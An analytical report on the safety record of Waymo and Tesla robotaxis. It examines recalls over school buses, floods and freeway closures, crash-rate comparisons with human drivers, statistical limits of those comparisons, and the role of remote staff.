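Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then proceeded before a school bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers noticed a rise in such events and found the cause in October. By 17 November Waymo had given every affected car an update that prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 cars in December.

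A shortage of examples doesn't explain this failure, because the cars had recognised the bus and were stopping or had stopped. An update meant to improve them then made them worse at a routine situation. More recordings of school buses might help a car recognise flashing lights, but they won't necessarily help if another part of the software makes it move.

The Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations it had documented. Five happened after Waymo said its updates had fixed the problem, The Robot Report noted, although some of those cars may not yet have received the new software. In one of the 19, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to the letter, which GovTech quoted. Wired reported in March 2026 that the violations continued even though the district had helped Waymo train its cars.

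The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, roughly two months after the fix. The NTSB described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The weather was clear and the road dry. A school bus on East Oltorf Street had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

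The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, some while the Waymo was waiting for the answer and one right behind it. Nobody was hurt.

Here a person made the decisive mistake, but the software seems to have asked because it was unsure about the bus's signals, even in good daylight. More training examples should help with that. Waymo could also have made the mistake less likely by requiring a second person to confirm a "No", since a wrong "No" may endanger a child, while a wrong "Yes" only delays the passengers by a few seconds.

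In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is bad for Waymo, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after, most would come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 3. NHTSA is keeping the totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

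Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This would be encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation.

The Austin case is therefore evidence against the idea that developers can find an edge case, add data and move on. Waymo had a clear legal rule, a cooperative school district and a situation that recurred every school day, and it still took months to make progress. This doesn't show that more data is useless, but Waymo's cars passed buses for at least two different reasons, a misplaced priority and a wrong answer from a person, and more examples of school buses would not directly fix either. NHTSA is still investigating the causes of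 the later incidents.

### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. Using a model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

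The sensors did well once they had something to measure. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), on 28 January, to consider whether the car had been cautious enough for the place and time. Its speed before the child appeared matters a great deal. At constant braking, a car loses the same amount of speed squared over each metre, so the distance that slowed the Waymo from 17 to 6 miles an hour would have stopped a car travelling at

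√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 miles an hour.

By Waymo's figures, a car going one mile an hour slower would have stopped at about the point of impact. In Waymo's comparison, its car reacted faster than the modelled driver, but both approached at the same speed. A careful person might have driven past a row of double-parked cars outside a school at 10 miles an hour, which requires no additional sensor.

The NTSB is investigating this crash too. Neither agency has published a conclusion.

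### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (The Next Web, 2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". On faster roads, the software could slow for such water without stopping.

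Detecting water is easier than measuring its depth. Muddy water hides the road from cameras, laser pulses mostly glance off smooth water, and radar doesn't reach the road through water either. A car with a detailed map could in principle estimate the depth, because still water is level. If the map shows that the road dips 60 centimetres below the height of the water's edge, the water is about 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point, unless the flood has washed the road away. A car without a good estimate should assume the water is too deep and stop.

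That day Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when flooding was more likely. It recalled 3,791 cars, including some with the sixth-generation hardware. In its filing, Waymo described these limits as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA listed the final remedy as not supplied and told Waymo to amend its report. ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) also refers to a video that may show another case.

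### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had the most trouble with freeway construction. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone.

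Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cause was the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). That would fit a car that drove through the gap between the cones because it gave too much priority to avoiding the traffic beside it.

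The cones also show that precise distances aren't enough. If cones stand 15 metres apart, lidar measures a gap that a car can easily fit through, but the car has to understand that the row means "keep out". Waymo's filing describes the cars as driving between the cones, so they had probably detected at least some of them. The evidence from Phoenix is less clear, because a car that "did not recognize" a sign may have missed it or misread it.

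Waymo recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

The fix wasn't enough. Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesperson called its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo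 shows it has taken effective corrective action (KQED, 2026, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall over closed lanes still had no permanent fix on 30 November, and Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The company attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances, and nobody had reported a collision or injury.

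This is stronger evidence than the Austin case that a failure can continue after a targeted fix. Waymo had identified the problem, changed both its software and its operations, and tested the changes before sending the cars back, but the cars still entered 11 closures in six weeks. The update may have made such incidents less common, but the filings don't give the number of freeway miles before and after it, so the rates can't be compared.

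### Police holding back traffic

The DMV also cited an incident the day after the Burlingame entries. Highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 in San Francisco were running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. A Waymo tried to pass them on the shoulder until police blocked its way. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes the car as unable to recognise the blockade. The car had almost certainly detected the police cars, because it was trying to go round them. It apparently treated them as slow traffic, and a lidar reading of their exact position wouldn't correct that mistake.

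The second November recall involved a Waymo that had followed the directions of an officer controlling traffic by hand. Something then blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

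A human driver would remember an officer's signal to wait even after a passing lorry blocked the view. The Waymo seems to have dropped the instruction when it could no longer see the officer, much as Uber's software lost the pedestrian's path whenever it changed her classification. A sensor with a better view might have prevented this particular collision, but remembering the officer's last signal would have prevented it too.

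### How many were failures of sensing

Each recall or investigation is one case in the table, except where incidents under the same heading had different causes. "Detected" means that the car's sensors and software registered the hazard, even if the software mislabelled it. The discussion of remote staff covers the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 instead.

| Case | What the car had detected | Classification |
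|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | The pedestrian, 5.6 seconds ahead | Detected but misjudged |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | The collision and, briefly, the pedestrian's legs | Detected but misjudged |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | The pickup | Detected but misjudged |
| Utility pole, 2024 | The pole | Detected but misjudged |
| Gates and chains, 2022–2024 | Unknown in each collision | Unclear |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The bus | Detected but misjudged |
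| School bus, Austin, 12 January 2026 | The bus, with doubt about its signals | Misjudged by a human |
| Other school-bus incidents after the update | Unknown | Unclear |
| Child, Santa Monica, 2026 | Nothing until the child emerged | Not detected in time |
| Flooded road, 2026 | The water | Detected but misjudged |
| Freeway closures, 2026 | Probably some of the cones | Unclear |
| Police traffic break, 2026 | The police cars, by inference | Detected but misjudged |
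| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | The officer, until something blocked the view | Detected but misjudged |

In eight of the 13 cases, the car misjudged something it had detected. One case was a failure to detect the hazard in time, one was a human error, and three are unclear. Even if all three unclear cases were failures of detection, misjudgements would outnumber detection failures by eight to four.

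The result is much less certain when counting incidents instead of cases. The filings and reports list 24 entries into freeway closures and 16 collisions with gates and chains, so the cause is unclear in at least 40 incidents. About 20 incidents were misjudgements, if each of the 12 school-bus citations counts as one misjudgement. The case count depends partly on grouping the 24 similar freeway incidents into a single row.

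The companies also supplied much of the evidence. In all six of Waymo's recall reports from February 2024 to its first freeway recall, the cause field is blank or marked "not reported". Waymo explains the faults elsewhere in the forms, but outsiders don't have the sensor recordings they would need to check its explanations. The evidence in the Tempe case is stronger because the NTSB examined the data itself.

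Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public. School buses carry cameras that record cars passing illegally, and road crews notice a robotaxi among their cones. If a car fails to detect debris but happens not to hit it, nobody may notice. Waymo also limits where and when its cars drive, which keeps them out of some of the weather in which sensors are most likely to fail.

The largest bias comes from the lidar and radar themselves. In an invented example, a fleet with only cameras has 100 detection failures and 20 misjudgements, and adding lidar and radar prevents 95 of the detection failures. The fleet's record then contains 5 detection failures and 20 misjudgements, so 80% of the recorded failures have nothing to do with sensing, although the extra sensors prevented most of the original 120. Waymo's failures are therefore good evidence that lidar and radar don't solve the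 problem of judgement, but they aren't evidence that a car can do without those sensors. The Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust that NHTSA is investigating are the kind that would be missing from Waymo's record if its extra sensors were working.

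## What the crash records of Waymo and Tesla show

Recalls and investigations show how robotaxis fail but not how often. Comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers requires a count of crashes, the miles driven and an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets. Waymo publishes all three. Tesla publishes less, and its driverless cars have only recently covered enough distance for a comparison.

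### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, this means about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. The count includes every crash in which anyone inside or outside the Waymo reported an injury, regardless of who caused the crash.

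For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction is 95%, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. A count that small depends a lot on luck. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
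| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, while the human rate varies more than threefold. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall percentage reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark there. Without San Francisco, the reduction is about 73%.

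The improvement also differs by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 involving no other road user instead of 72. The improvement was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In many of the rear-end crashes, the other driver probably ran into the Waymo. Airbags usually fire in the vehicle that hits something head-on, and the Waymo's own airbag fired in only about one in six of the crashes in which any airbag fired (0.05 of 0.29 per million miles). For human drivers, the share is about two thirds (1.06 of 1.61 per million miles).

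### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers build their benchmark from police crash records and estimates of total mileage for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles. They also leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, so the benchmark doesn't cover the roads where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026.

They then adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose people crash six times per million miles in a city's centre and twice per million in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, the fair comparison is a human rate of 5 crashes per million miles.

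The researchers also correct for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 74%. Excluding San Francisco as well would lower it to about 60%, which is still a large reduction. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

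The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the rate per driver is the right comparison. In 2022 American police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, but only 1.9 crashes.

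Waymo counts only crashes that involved contact with its car, because police records leave out vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo stopped abruptly and made two other cars collide, the crash would not appear in the comparison.

### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo supplies the crash reports, the mileage and most of the research, so outside checks matter. It publishes its data files so that other researchers can repeat the calculation, and its papers on the method have passed peer review. Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, also compared insurance claims, which are useful because they depend partly on who was at fault. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. That study was not fully independent either, because Waymo took part in it.

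David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has praised Waymo for publishing its crash and mileage data, though his praise does not independently confirm its results. Quartz relayed two criticisms from a Los Angeles Times report in July 2026. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, and very severe crashes are so rare that the counts remain small. Critics also want more studies by people with no ties to the company.

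Waymo acknowledges other gaps. It can't adjust for time of day because the mileage estimates for human drivers are annual averages. Its cities get little snow. When the police report needed to classify an injury as serious doesn't arrive in time, Waymo marks the case as unknown, so the count of three may be too low.

The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would do better, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive. If their injury crash rate were half the average, it would still be nearly three times Waymo's.

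Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, which lowers their injury count a little. But this can't explain most of the difference, because airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any airbag fired are also down by 82%.

A more important limit is that the comparison counts only harm. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes without injuring anybody, so those failures don't raise its injury rate. A fleet can have an excellent crash record while repeating a mistake that will eventually hurt someone.

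### What a record with no crashes can prove

Suppose a car has some dangerous event at an average rate of *r* per mile, and events occur independently. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *r* = 2.996 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles on American roads, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Less severe outcomes are more common, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles.

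| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show the car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury (Waymo's benchmark) | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death (Waymo's benchmark) | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A car with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a car ten times safer would have a 26% chance of at least one death over that distance. After one death, the 95% upper bound on the car's death rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of miles driven, and the distance needed to show that it is safer than human drivers rises to 435 million miles.

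If Waymo's fleet kept up its spring pace, it passed 275 million miles in July. That proves nothing by itself, because the 275-million-mile rule assumes that nobody has died, and Waymo doesn't list deaths separately from serious injuries. The company says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is weaker evidence than real driving, because the simulations include only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have.

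A measured crash rate includes every crash, whatever its cause, so nobody has to list the rare situations first, and Koopman's heavy tail ceiling doesn't undermine it. But Koopman's warning that software updates can make old miles less relevant still applies. The method also assumes that crashes are independent, and a faulty update that reached every car on the same morning would break that assumption. Waymo drove 50.7 million of its 271.3 million miles between April and June 2026, so the total reflects recent software more than old versions, but it still mixes many versions.

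### Tesla's robotaxis with safety monitors

Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gave the first widely quoted crash total for Tesla's monitored robotaxis in Austin. In *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often. Gioino also compared them with a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA, which put their crash rate more than eight times higher.

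Both comparisons are unfair to Tesla. A company running a robotaxi must report any contact that allegedly causes any damage, while police generally record a crash only if the damage is substantial. The 14 crashes include one in which a Tesla backed into an object at 1 mile an hour and another in which a Tesla was standing still when it collided with a bus. The figure of 500,000 miles also appears to be the distance per crash rather than per crashed vehicle.

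| Human yardstick | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One crash every 500,000 miles | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| One minor collision every 229,000 miles | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| The same, if police hear of only 40% of crashes | 6.6 | 2.1 |

The last row uses NHTSA's estimate that at least 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Even that comparison is probably too harsh, because the row covers all American roads, including motorways, and city streets have more crashes per mile. Many of the collisions Waymo reports are also minor. In 41% of those that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

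The same method would also make Waymo look worse than human drivers, even though its cars injure far fewer people per mile. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an article in a newsletter critical of Tesla. Even if only half of those reports came from Waymo's driverless cars, that would be about one every 200,000 miles, which is more frequent than the minor collisions in Tesla's figure for human drivers.

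Tesla made its record hard to judge. It asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions of all its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, which Waymo and Zoox did not do. In May 2026 it released 17 of the descriptions, covering July 2025 to March 2026. The average speed was 5.9 miles an hour, and several of the cars had stopped when another vehicle hit them, according to EVwire, a news site on electric vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* acknowledged that most of the crashes weren't the system's fault. At least two happened while a remote operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, so those crashes are poor evidence about the cameras or the software.

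The monitors also bias the record in Tesla's favour, because the crashes they prevent aren't counted. Without knowing how often they intervened, we can't tell from the 14 crashes whether Tesla's software drove better or worse than people.

### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. Fox Business reported that by Tesla's earnings call in July, the driverless cars had covered 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Elluswamy said any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas.

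Even if "notable" meant any injury, zero events in 380,000 miles allow a rate of up to

3 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 7.9 per million miles,

which is more than twice the human benchmark of 3.77. A fleet that injured people exactly as often as human drivers would expect 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have about a 24% chance of none.

Tesla's mileage has since grown quickly. On 3 September Tesla announced a million "unsupervised" miles, which Electrek noted meant miles in cars without a human driver. In the week ending 18 October the fleet drove 558,000 miles, 438,000 of them in Austin. Musk said the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that Waymo's Austin figure of 406,000 miles a week was an average for April to June, and that Waymo had driven about seven times as far as Tesla nationally, at 3.9 million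 miles a week.

On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, said it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. The total is plausible for driverless miles alone. The fleet had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September and roughly another million in the first 18 days of October. Over the next six weeks its daily average rose from about 80,000 miles to about 230,000, according to 常岩CY (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, on a Chinese car blog. If the rise was steady, the fleet added about 7 million miles in those 45 days. The paid service had already logged 2.4 million miles by July, mostly supervised, as EVwire reported, so a total that included those should be higher than 10 million.

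Tesla is driving about 1.6 million miles a week, about 40% of Waymo's average last spring. But public crash reports stop at the end of September, so they don't yet cover about 8 million of Tesla's 10 million miles.

Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes up to then, with three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Mileage grew faster than crashes, so the counts don't show the cars getting worse, although the newsletter calls the trend a deterioration. The cars had driven roughly half a million miles by the end of July, with about 19 crashes per million miles. In August and September they drove about 1.5 million miles and had 15 crashes, or 10 per million. The counts are small, and most of the crashes were minor contacts.

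Injuries are a better measure. Motorhead's tally includes one driverless crash with an injury, apparently the one described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. In September, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. One such crash in 2 million miles gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, which is below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin.

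This is the first real evidence that camera-only robotaxis may injure people less often than human drivers do, but it is fragile. With two injury crashes, the bound would be about 3.2 and the margin would almost disappear. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes a 5-mile-an-hour crash in Austin that also led to a minor injury and hospital treatment, but doesn't make clear whether the car was driverless. (The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat robotaxi.) Reports can also change, as when Tesla revised one from July 2025, first filed as property damage only, to add that somebody had gone to hospital. The benchmark is also for the parts of Austin where Waymo drives, while some of Tesla's miles were in other cities.

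Serious injuries will take longer to assess. The human benchmark for Austin is 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, so Tesla needs about 18 million miles without one. At the current pace, it could reach that total in early January 2027 if the 10 million miles were all driverless.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more miles from customers who supervise FSD. It opened a safety page with a running total in November 2025, weeks after Waymo's other co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called on companies to release more data. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) put the total at 6.4 billion miles, and it has since passed 10 billion. Tesla said these drivers went about 5 million miles between major collisions, according to O'Kane's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (2025).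 Tesla's figure for the average American driver is 699,000 miles, which TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* also quotes. The ratio is about seven to one, and Tesla now claims nine to one.

With billions of miles, chance is no longer a problem, but if Tesla counts the two groups' crashes differently, more miles won't correct the error. In a letter published on 16 June (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's method. They relied heavily on a Reuters investigation and made four main objections.

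One problem is that Tesla counted crashes in its own cars in which an airbag fired, but compared them with federal figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. Towing is more common, since a car with a broken wheel needs a tow even if no airbag fired. If there were twice as many tow-away crashes as airbag crashes, a system as safe as human drivers would look twice as safe. The letter points out that federal data include a separate category for airbag crashes, so Tesla could have avoided the mismatch.

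The senators also object, fairly, that Tesla compares its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. But age explains only a small part of the sevenfold difference. The Swiss Re study compared Waymo with all drivers and with drivers of recent cars, and the two results together imply that recent cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars overall. Adjusting for that would reduce the sevenfold difference to roughly sixfold.

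The third objection concerns drivers who take over just before a crash. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over to escape a software mistake and hits something eight seconds later, Tesla would not count it as an FSD crash. The 30-second window may include crashes the software had nothing to do with, because a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 900 metres in that time. Publishing crash counts for both windows would show how much the choice matters.

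Fourth, Tesla relies on data its cars send automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing. NHTSA can't fill this gap, because it doesn't require companies to report their mileage, and Tesla redacts details of its FSD crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three fatal crashes about which the public can learn little from NHTSA's redacted records.

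Motorhead gives another example of how crash counts can mislead without mileage. Crashes that set off an airbag while a Tesla driver assistance system was in use rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, from about 350 a year earlier. But use of the system was also growing, and the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. City streets are more dangerous per mile than highways, so the overall crash rate could rise even if the software got better on every type of road.

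Even a perfect count of crashes would measure the software and its supervising driver together. If the software made a mistake that would cause a major collision once every 10,000 miles, and drivers caught 99.8% of those mistakes, there would be one major collision every 5 million miles, which is Tesla's figure. Software that made such a mistake once every million miles, with drivers who caught 80% of them, would have the same record. Without drivers, the first system would have 100 times as many major collisions as the second. Tesla's supervised record therefore can't show how safe its cars would be without supervision, and the driverless miles are much better evidence for that.

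### What the two fleets reveal about lidar

Waymo's crash record can't show how much lidar contributes, even when compared with Tesla's, because the two fleets also differ in their maps, operating limits, remote staff, software and years of practice. Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin, for instance, initially stopped running at 11 p.m., so they missed part of the night, when lidar should help most.

Much of Waymo's advantage probably doesn't depend on lidar. Over half of the injury crashes it avoided, relative to the benchmark, were collisions at junctions or crashes involving no other road user. A camera-only car that obeyed signals and kept to a safe speed should avoid many of them too. The pedestrian figures are more relevant to the value of lidar, since some of those 93 expected crashes would have happened in the dark, but Waymo doesn't break them down by lighting.

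If Tesla's driverless cars match Waymo's injury rate over a long distance on similar streets, it will show that a car doesn't need lidar to reach that rate on those streets. A higher rate would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be the missing sensors, the software, the maps or a quicker expansion into new cities.

Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin. If Tesla's true rate there were twice as high, 17 million miles would produce about 18 injury crashes instead of 9, and a standard statistical test would detect the difference about four times in five. Tesla could cover that distance within months. Waymo's cars have had only one injury crash with a pedestrian every 39 million miles, so the same test for pedestrian crashes would take about 350 million miles, or more than four years at Tesla's present pace. Even if Tesla's count were higher, only the recordings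 from each crash could show whether the cameras had failed to detect the pedestrian or the software had reacted badly.

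## Safety cases, operating limits and remote staff

Waymo could not make its cars handle flooded roads or closed freeway lanes reliably, so it kept them away from places where they might encounter them. If a car still encounters a situation its software can't handle, it can stop or request advice from a person. Waymo also has to convince regulators, and ideally the public, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

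### Operating limits and stopping when unsure

An operating limit often replaces a hard problem with an easier one. A car that stays off a flood-prone street in heavy rain doesn't have to judge how deep the water is, although somebody has to predict the flood. Such limits work for conditions that a company can check before a trip, such as the city, the hour or the forecast, but they work badly for conditions that begin during the trip, such as fog or new roadwork.

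California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its cars are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside the operating limits in its application. To change those limits, the company must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles within the new ones.

If conditions change mid-trip, a Level 4 car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines as "a stable and stopped condition" that reduces risk. Stopping reduces risk only if the car stops in the right place, because another vehicle may hit a car stopped in a motorway lane.

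In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith recalls pushing for four years for a minimum standard in SAE's definition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably at Level 3. Level 3 is an odd label for a car with nobody inside to take over, but his complaint is fair, because without a minimum standard a company can count a badly placed stop as a safe one.

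### What remote staff may do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) that its remote staff can only give information or advice, and that a lorry acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the lorry should still be able to get to safety, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

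The other companies described similar arrangements, but Tesla's staff can also drive the car.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 150 milliseconds from US sites, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
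| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Several US sites | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds |

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

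*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats the delays as a serious danger, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. Delay matters much less when remote staff only give advice, since a person takes seconds to read a question and answer it. It matters more for Tesla, because remote operators were driving its robotaxis during at least two crashes. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

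The report also criticises Waymo for using staff without US driving licences. Half of its remote staff work in the Philippines and hold local licences, which California accepts. But the person who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain that mistake.

### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars get help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests means little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. It added that the rate of requests per mile has fallen.

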